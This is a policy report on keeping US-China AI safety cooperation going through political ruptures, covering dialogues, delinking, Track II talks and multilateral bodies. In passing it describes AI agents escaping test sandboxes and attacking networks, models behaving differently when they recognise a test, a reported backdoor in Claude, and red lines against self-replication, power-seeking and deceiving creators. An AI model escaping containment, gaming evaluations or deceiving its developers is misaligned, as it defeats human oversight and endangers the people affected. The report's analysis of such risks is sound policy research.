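# Institutional designs for keeping AI safety cooperation alive through geopolitical rupture

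## Contact between rivals on AI safety, and what can interrupt it

AI safety cooperation is joint work or exchange between states, laboratories or scientists to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. The United States and China matter most to it because their companies build the most capable AI models, but they are military and commercial rivals, and their official contact on AI has already lapsed once. According to Fudan University, the two presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open a government dialogue, and their teams met in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments then held no official talks for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental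 dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks.

A rupture is a break in political relations that interrupts cooperation. Institutional design means the choices that might help contact survive a rupture: who takes part, where they meet, which laws protect them, and what they have promised to do in an emergency.

### What the cooperation consists of

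Agreeing on shared vocabulary is the easiest kind of contact. The two sides settle what they mean by an incident, a high-risk use or a loss of control, so that a message means the same thing to both. Experts can do much of this by correspondence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes the American and Chinese texts of an agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September 2026. The texts match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. That difference is unlikely to cause confusion. A more serious gap is that neither quoted passage defines an "incident", though both promise a channel for reporting one. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the May summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington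 think tank, proposed shared definitions of high-risk uses within a set of non-binding guidelines. He argued that terrorists and criminals will otherwise pick whichever country's model has the fewest restrictions.

Joint research needs more, because scientists have to be able to meet and publish their findings without damaging their careers. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Chinese and American researchers have increasingly limited chances to deal with each other directly. She asks for safe venues, online or in third countries, and for some assurance that attending a technical meeting will not make later travel harder or draw regulatory scrutiny to a participant's employer. Permission to publish also matters because a safety finding that stays inside one country protects only that country's models.

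Testing methods are meant to show whether a model is dangerous before it is released. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports examples that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave at a Brookings event in October. They included how to test a system that may behave differently once it recognises the test, and how to build a sandbox, a sealed environment for trials, that will hold a capable model. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange practices of this kind.

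Technical staff can compare testing methods on paper through regular meetings. To confirm that a test gives the same result on the other side's models, they need access to those models, and for unreleased ones that means access to the laboratory. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected such cooperation to be largely technical, since both countries already assess AI systems. The United States does so through its standards agency, and China does so by licensing chatbots and requiring algorithms to be registered. The main obstacle, he wrote, is that many dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value, and neither country is likely to give them up. A country with a good test for such an ability can also use it to measure how strong the weapon is.

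Incident warnings are prompt messages that something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its test environment or criminals finding a way to misuse one. The line has to work at any hour, and the person who answers has to understand the message and be able to act on it. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" here. The people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. As a modest start, she would have named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. At the October event, Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information about incidents, at first perhaps only what is already public, and shares more over time.

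Checks on compliance are the most demanding kind of contact. If two states promise to hold back from some kind of AI development, each will want evidence that the other has kept its promise. That may mean inspectors in data centres and laboratories or access to company records. The two countries are a long way from this. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings audience that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate it. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Sheehan likewise favoured technical exchanges that improve safety without binding either side.

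### Why a break matters

The case for keeping contact open is strongest when the danger is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Nobody orders an accident with such a system, so unlike an ordinary attack, it gives the victim no evidence about anyone's intentions.

Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company escapes and begins breaking into Chinese power networks. The company may know within hours that this is a malfunction, but Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American servers. If the two countries have a working emergency line, someone can call to explain what the agent is and how to stop it. Otherwise, the defenders have to work out the cause from the traces the agent left. Xiao warns that governments in this position may have too little time and information to tell failure from attack, so an accident could set off retaliation.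 The American government could publish a warning instead, but criminal groups would then also learn which systems were open to attack.

Xiao's example is an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao treats the episode as evidence for international cooperation, but it seems to be better evidence that openly published models are useful, since her account includes no contact between the two governments, or even between American and Chinese engineers.

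A break in contact also changes how precautions look. A government that makes its laboratories slow down to investigate a fault loses progress immediately, and it wants to know whether its rival will slow down too. Officials who can talk to their counterparts can explain the fault and ask for a matching step. Without that contact, the delay looks like a concession to people at home and an opportunity to the rival. This pressure exists even when relations are good. Werbach says the Trump administration bases its policy on the belief that AI is a race that can and should be won. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

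When contact stops, it also becomes harder for each side to check its suspicions about the other. In 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, and the Chinese company Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude. American officials meanwhile weighed extra security reviews of Chinese models. Either concern may be well founded. Governments that have stopped talking will tend to plan as if the worst explanation were true, but technical staff who meet regularly could at least examine the evidence together.

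### The channels as of December 2026

The two countries have official channels and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who have no authority to commit their governments.

- Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts a fourth meeting in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
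- The China-U.S. AI Dialogue is a government exchange on risks and benefits, which the leaders established in September with a next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).
- A bilateral channel for AI incidents is part of the same agreement.
- The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".
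- The regular trade consultations also deal with AI, as they did in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries to discuss extreme risks, and have met in Beijing and Shanghai.
- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University hold Track II talks on AI and security.
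- A Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy covered AI at its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, as recorded in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

Both countries also belong to wider bodies that deal with AI.

- The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).
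- The G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) bring the two leaders together each year if both choose to attend.
- The International Organization for Standardization includes the national standards bodies of both countries, which work on AI standards in a joint committee.

Xiao writes that some in Washington regard China's newer World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as a rival institution.

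The newest entries are the least certain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. It mentions neither the exchange due that month nor a working incident channel. Bessent did return from Shenzhen with one result, an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

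The official channels also depend on the same few people and the same political mood. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists what analysts think could spoil that mood: new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal, and shifting politics in Washington.

### Grades of rupture, and what survival means

Ruptures differ greatly in depth, and an arrangement that can live through one kind may be useless in another. Four grades cover the range.

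| Grade | What happens | Example | What cooperation tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic freeze | Governments remain at peace but suspend official meetings | After Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones | Official dialogues |
| Sanctions | A state forbids its people by law to deal with named persons, companies or institutions on the other side | In August 2022 the United States put Skoltech, a Moscow research university that MIT had helped to found, on its sanctions list | Payments, equipment and joint projects |
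| Limited war | The cooperating states fight each other, within bounds of place or aim | Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands from April to June 1982 | Diplomatic relations and most travel |
| Major war | The cooperating powers fight each other with most of their strength | Britain and Germany fought from 1939 to 1945 | Nearly all direct and lawful contact |

The grade describes relations between the cooperating parties themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war between those two countries but led to a freeze and sanctions between Russia and the United States. Grades can overlap. American export controls keep the best AI chips from China while the two countries' presidents hold friendly summits.

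Even the mildest grade of interruption can last for months. Chivvis (2026), in a history of the Biden administration's dealings with China, dates a new strategic channel between senior officials to May 2023. It dates the summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, to November 2023, fifteen months after Pelosi's visit. At that summit the leaders agreed to the first AI dialogue. Neglect can also interrupt contact. The later silence on AI fits none of the four grades neatly. No single crisis seems to have started it, and a change of president in Washington fell in the middle.

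The term "survival" needs the same care, because it can mean that a body still exists, that it still meets, or that it still does its job. A body still exists if nobody has dissolved it or withdrawn from it. An incident channel still does its job if a true warning arrives in time and the recipient believes it.

The first AI dialogue shows how much these senses can differ. It met only once, in Geneva, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The dialogue's existence on paper appears to have been worth little, since the leaders had to agree again in 2026 to hold one. Only the third sense counts directly toward protection against misaligned AI, though reviving a body that merely exists may be quicker than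 building a new one.

### Whether design or politics decides

People who have studied these contacts disagree about how much their form matters. Some think good design can keep cooperation going through a rupture, and some recent events fit that view. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal. In November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, and Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups from the September summit could help stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

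The opposing view is that these arrangements last only while leaders want them to. The same events fit this view equally well, since both presidents plainly wanted the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao, who favours cooperation, thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and Chan says a "green light from the top" in Beijing matters a lot. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat the earlier talks largely as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that uses talks to improve relations can also end them to show displeasure.

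Whether institutional design or politics keeps contact going can be tested only when relations break, because both views predict that contact will continue while relations are good. If design matters, arrangements with different rules should fare differently in the same rupture, whereas if politics decides, they should last only as long as the governments want to keep talking, however carefully they were drafted.

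## The case for keeping AI safety apart from other disputes

Delinking means keeping cooperation on one subject out of bargaining and retaliation over others. People who favour it for AI think American and Chinese experts can keep discussing how models fail while their governments quarrel over tariffs, chips and Taiwan, as long as neither government uses the safety talks as leverage. The idea comes from functionalism, the theory that countries cooperate most durably through bodies that each serve one practical need.

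### Mitrany's theory and Haas's amendment

The political scientist David Mitrany set out functionalism in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. The League of Nations had failed, and many of his contemporaries wanted to replace it with a federation of states. Mitrany thought governments that distrusted each other would never hand their sovereignty to a common parliament, but might jointly run services they all needed. He proposed a separate body for each need, with only the powers its task required. Railways would have a continental authority, shipping an intercontinental one, and aviation and broadcasting worldwide ones. Countries would not have to trust each other at the start, because trust would grow as they worked together. After years of solving practical problems together, people would be used to cooperating and would have something to lose by stopping.

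Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, connects the theory with Mitrany's admiration for the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that ran dams and power stations across several states without changing their borders, and for international business. Mitrany advised Unilever until 1960. Rosenboim also observes that the pamphlet gave few practical details, although it later influenced the founding of some United Nations agencies.

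Mitrany's scheme works only if people can tell technical questions from political ones, and if governments leave the technical ones alone. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, doubted both. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries pooled the two industries. A common market in steel works badly if each country sets its own freight rates, so cooperation on steel created pressure for cooperation on transport. Haas called this spillover. He thought it happened only if officials, firms and trade unions wanted it, and they would push only for tasks they cared about, which are seldom purely technical.

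Haas's amendment poses a problem for delinking. If cooperation spreads because subjects are connected, disputes can spread the same way. For example, a test of a model's hacking ability and an export control on chips both bear on which country has the stronger cyber weapons. A government may also keep safety talks small because it fears they will lead to looser chip controls or to limits on its own models. Advocates of delinking in AI mostly keep Mitrany's separation of tasks and promise little spillover, at least at first.

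### How to insulate the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, give the fullest recent statement of the position. They want the official US-China dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government agencies, not a negotiation in which one side adopts a test or delays a model in return for something from the other. Each government would do what it thought right at home and tell the other about it. They base this proposal on the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. By their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's.

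MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three subjects off the agenda of safety talks: chip export controls, Chinese access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and pressure on China to restrict its openly published models. The rule would also prevent American officials from using the talks to hold back Chinese AI. Some supporters of tighter chip controls accept part of this. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls and still wants the dialogue to deal only with safety. But he also hopes for agreements that constrain both countries' AI development, which would bring bargaining back into the talks.

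A low public profile also insulates cooperation from other disputes. Canceling a famous meeting is useful to a government because everyone notices. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024) describes deliberately discreet meetings, held in neutral countries, of experts assembled by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. They can let outsiders try out an idea without taking responsibility for it.

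Private funding also makes talks harder to disrupt, since a hostile administration cannot cut a budget it does not provide. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), contrasts these talks with climate cooperation, which relied on presidents and their envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. But private money protects only against government budget cuts. A foundation can lose interest, and a government can still refuse a visa or forbid its scientists to travel.

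### Subjects that give little away

The remaining kind of insulation is to choose subjects on which neither side has much to lose by talking. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, worked through four areas of research in this way. For each they considered whether joint work would:

- advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities;
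- help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead;
- reveal other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
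| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as safety frameworks for AI companies, a common definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and joint reviews of the scientific literature. Producing them mostly means recording what both sides already know, which explains the low ratings. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own interests.

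Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system without having to trust whoever makes it. The claim might be that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, or that a data centre used no more than a stated amount of computing power. Confirming a claim does little to improve a model, but developing the tools with a partner carries risks. Building a check into a chip may require close knowledge of the chip, and the partner could plant a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

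Governments can also agree on verification research far more easily than on verification itself. Scientists can build and test a tool years before any government consents to inspections. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment took place in 1988, when relations were already improving, so it is weak evidence for what rivals can do when relations are bad.

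Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Some of it can be shared without revealing much, such as Inspect, software for testing AI models from Britain's AI safety institute. A shared computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model as well as to study one.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, and sharing them is risky largely because of elicitation, the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Researchers found some years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" sharply improved its answers, and developers have since put the instruction into some products. A tester who shares such a technique also shares a way to make models stronger. A test of weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge, and it gives anyone building a dangerous model a score to aim for.

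Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, but they don't rule out the other two. Their ratings are informed judgements, and the analysis deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of work would do. The ratings also fit poorly with what many people want the two governments to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposed agenda starts with hacking and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it centres on testing methods. Bucknall and colleagues single out testing for these dangers as likely to expose specialist secrets. The two governments could partly avoid this by sharing the procedure, such as when to test and which results should delay a release, while each keeps its test questions to itself.

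Harmless subjects may not last longest, either. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work, to score twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined both groups' scores for feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity and non-state actors. This is weak evidence, since it comes from thirteen people who were mostly one former diplomat's contacts. Still, the leading topics are among the most sensitive available, and governments may stay engaged on dangers they both fear when they would lose interest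 in a safer subject.

Chinese experts have made the opposite case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that nuclear weapons and similar systems are too sensitive for the two governments to be very open about them soon. He would have them build on the military principles they have already agreed on and do their practical work in other areas. There seems to be enough common ground for that. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and Trump has since revoked one of the main American ones, Biden's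 order on AI.

### How the unofficial talks have fared

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the best evidence that insulation works. It began in October 2019. Xu (2025), in China Daily, reports that Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, counted eleven rounds by January 2025. The fourteenth took place in Munich in February 2026 with more than 40 participants, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). The dialogue therefore held three rounds in about thirteen months, while the two governments held no official talks on AI. Its earlier pace was about two rounds a year, so the lack of official talks does not seem to have slowed it.

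The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary. At their ninth round, in February 2024, the teams took up six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set out and compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published, rather than trying to agree on a single one, so that a reader in either country could see what the other side meant. Neither team had to concede anything, which probably helps explain why the work continued. The glossary was published in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026. A month later, the Munich round worked on the vocabulary of "loss of control", the subject closest to misaligned AI.

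The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists instead of security experts, have been held five times, and most meetings led to a joint statement.

- At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 they called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records.
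- In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these included systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators.
- In Venice in September 2024 they asked states to prepare for emergencies, to make developers show that their models would stay within the red lines, and to support independent research on verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is the result.
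- In Shanghai in July 2025 they discussed the risk that AI systems will deceive people.
- In London in April 2026 they turned to hacking and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The London signatories expected non-state actors with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted to go beyond voluntary promises to a legal compact requiring testing before release. Loss of control, which had been central in Beijing, appeared mainly as a warning about what might come later. Hacking by AI had become a pressing danger by then, and that alone may explain the change in emphasis. But AI hacking is also the subject on which both governments say they want to cooperate, which gives scientists who hope to influence them a reason to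 choose it.

There are other unofficial channels. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, has counted twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. One of them, described in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025.

Drawing on this record, Li argues that policy cooperation collapsed in 2025 while cooperation on research about AI governance survived and even grew. He gives three reasons. First, a misaligned system endangers people in both countries, so knowledge about it is useful whatever the governments do. Second, AI had no established international body to assess its risks, as the climate has in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so researchers filled the gap. Third, people who had worked together, notably at Oxford's Centre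 for the Governance of AI, by then held posts in many institutions and could keep in touch if one channel closed.

Li's claim that contact survived is well supported, but his claim that it grew is less so. He lists events without comparing their number over time, and one of them, the launch of a Chinese network of safety institutions in February 2025, was domestic. Figures on joint publication don't settle whether contact grew. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner in AI safety papers since 2017, but they leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Li's second reason has also weakened now that the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. As for personal networks, only one of the five people whose careers he traces from the Oxford centre went on to work in China.

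The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has survived a pandemic, a trade war, the crisis over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and two changes of American president. On the scale used in this report, these count as freezes, along with some of the restrictions that belong to sanctions. The United States and China have not fought each other in that time, so the dialogue offers no evidence about whether such talks would survive a war. The record of the older technical unions in two world wars is a closer test.

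Even for freezes, the record doesn't show whether insulation protected the talks or both governments simply wanted them to continue. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Chinese participants work closer to their government than the Americans do, and could hardly have kept coming for six years if Beijing had objected. Delinking requires both sides to agree, and China has often refused it in official talks.

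### Insulation against influence

Unofficial talks commit governments to nothing, so governments have little reason to cancel them, but also little reason to act on the results.

The strongest sign that the experts influenced their governments concerns nuclear weapons. By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use them, and seven months later Biden and Xi said much the same. The experts may have helped bring this about, although MacCarthy and Schonander's account suggests that each government may already have held that view. The evidence on vocabulary suggests less influence, because the teams had worked on shared terms for years, yet the published passages of the September 2026 agreement left "incident" undefined.

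Li explains the gap differently for each country. In Washington, private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the unofficial talks, while the think tanks that brief Congress depend largely on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and the two groups seldom mix. In China, researchers are closer to the state, so their advice is more likely to reach officials, but American colleagues have to wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or a government message.

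He proposes three remedies:

- Liaison staff would carry results from the unofficial talks to the bodies that write national standards, NIST in the United States and TC260 in China.
- Governments would hire more people from the talks. Li's example is Jade Leung, who worked at the Oxford centre and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.
- Participants would brief policymakers regularly, and Washington would come to see the talks as "intelligence, not concession".

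The liaison staff seem the safest of these, because a definition can enter a national standard without any diplomatic agreement. Hiring is harder in Washington than in London, since years of meetings with Chinese counterparts may count against someone who needs a security clearance. The briefing proposal could do serious damage, because if American participants become known as a source of intelligence, that gives Chinese scientists good reason to stay at home and Beijing good reason to stop them from travelling.

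Kimmel wants governments to do more of the outreach. They could ask companies and scientists for public comments before official talks, explain what they need to know, and send people to the sidelines of the unofficial meetings. Participants could then keep their independence, though more attention from officials would make the meetings less discreet.

Others would put the experts inside the official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical staff in the same delegation, because the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the delegations were mismatched, drifted into politics and trade. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with technical subgroups that include industry. They argue from past US-China dialogues that such contact lasts when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful.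 Regular working-level contact, between technical staff below the rank of minister, would get results to people with the power to act, but it would give up private money and deniability. Godek and Elmgren's main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. Its meetings had a narrow scope and a regular schedule, but China still cancelled them, along with other military talks, over Pelosi's visit. They resumed in April 2024.

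## The case for many channels instead of one

China cancelled the maritime safety meetings unilaterally in 2022. Either party can end a two-country arrangement, even one with a narrow scope and discreet meetings. Two proposals address this weakness. Under the first, governments would place AI safety work in multilateral bodies, which a dissatisfied member can leave but not shut down. Under the second, they would keep several channels with overlapping tasks, so that losing one does not end all contact.

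### Ostrom and Landau on overlap

In a polycentric arrangement, several independent bodies deal with the same problem, with no single centre. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed the idea from studies of local services. In the early 1970s many reformers wanted to merge the small police departments around American cities. Ostrom and her students compared similar neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis and found that the small departments generally served residents at least as well as the city force. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, she argued that cities, firms and countries should act without waiting for a global treaty. Smaller efforts can start sooner, and people can learn from each other's mistakes.

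Her local cases took place under a shared legal authority, which rival states lack. The police departments all worked under the same state law, and the Californian water users she had studied earlier could settle their quarrels in court. She was also asking how cooperation starts and improves, not whether it survives a rupture.

Martin Landau, another American political scientist, came closer to that question in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau was responding to administrative reformers who treated duplicated offices as waste. He argued that engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, and that the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate courts, works similarly. But a spare helps only if it can do the work of the part it replaces and the same fault does not disable both.

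### How much a spare channel is worth

Suppose each of three channels has a 40% chance of surviving a rupture. The number is invented, since nobody has the data to estimate it. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 78%.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent channels at once. Suppose half of all ruptures close every channel, while each channel's overall chance of surviving stays at 40%. Each channel must then survive 80% of the remaining ruptures, because half of 80% is 40%. In those milder ruptures, the chance that all three channels fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But milder ruptures are only half the cases, so the overall chance that at least one channel survives is 0.5 × 0.992, or about 50%.

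| Number of channels | Chance that at least one survives, if all are independent | The same chance, if half of ruptures close every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | about 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Under the second assumption, a third channel adds less than two percentage points to the chance that at least one survives, and adding more channels can't raise that chance above 50%. Making the channels less alike helps much more. If only a quarter of ruptures closed every channel, three channels, each still with a 40% chance of surviving, would have a 67% chance that at least one survives.

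### One central body or several

The main debate about the structure of AI governance has been about effectiveness in ordinary times. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body would carry more political weight and be cheaper for small states and charities to take part in, since they would have one set of meetings to attend. But it would also be slow to set up and hard to change, and powerful states might demand weak rules as a condition of joining. They thought a well-designed central body could do better than scattered ones, but a bad one that states could not easily replace might be worse. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and advised watching whether the separate bodies began to coordinate.

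If the two rivals meet in only one place, their contact ends when either withdraws, so the risk of rupture favors having several channels. But it also favors having a body that every country belongs to, where the rivals can meet without having to set up a venue in the middle of a crisis.

### The multilateral bodies of 2026

Of the five main multilateral arrangements on AI safety, only the two at the United Nations already cover both rivals, although some of the others are open to new members.

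| Arrangement | Who belongs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Two experts, though the government opposed the panel | Two experts |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states | Eligible, though the government opposed it | Eligible |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes of nine countries and the European Union | Member | Not a member |
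| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding states | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six states at first, plus companies and research groups | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The UN panel is the best evidence for the multilateral proposal because it began work even though the United States, which has one of the two leading AI industries, objected. The General Assembly created the panel, along with the Global Dialogue, in August 2025. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members, for a term beginning in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach". According to the UN, the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel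 published its first findings less than five months later.

Ukraine abstained from that vote because one of the proposed experts, Andrei Neznamov, works for a Russian state-owned bank, but the Assembly appointed him with the rest. At least on paper, then, a panel of individuals can include experts from countries whose governments are in deep conflict.

Washington could still put pressure on the panel through its members' employers. Only two of the 40 members sit as Americans, but judging by the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, at least eleven hold posts at American universities or companies, including the member from Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four work mainly for large American technology firms. An employer that feared trouble with the US government could ask its employees on the panel to step back. Governments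 also do not approve the panel's reports. This independence makes it harder for them to block an unwelcome finding, but easier to ignore it.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, so it is more exposed to their disputes. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI, which included support for the panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the second Dialogue. Multilateral bodies may be hard to close, but they bring in disputes that have little to do with AI safety.

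The two rivals also sit together on the UN Security Council, where either can veto a resolution but neither can exclude the other from meetings. In September 2026, France used its Council presidency to hold the body's first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

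The institutes' network does more technical work and leaves China out. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Werbach writes that the Trump administration narrowed this kind of work to cybersecurity and alignment, where it saw possible catastrophic harm. The network has lasted through a change of American president, but with a new name and a smaller agenda.

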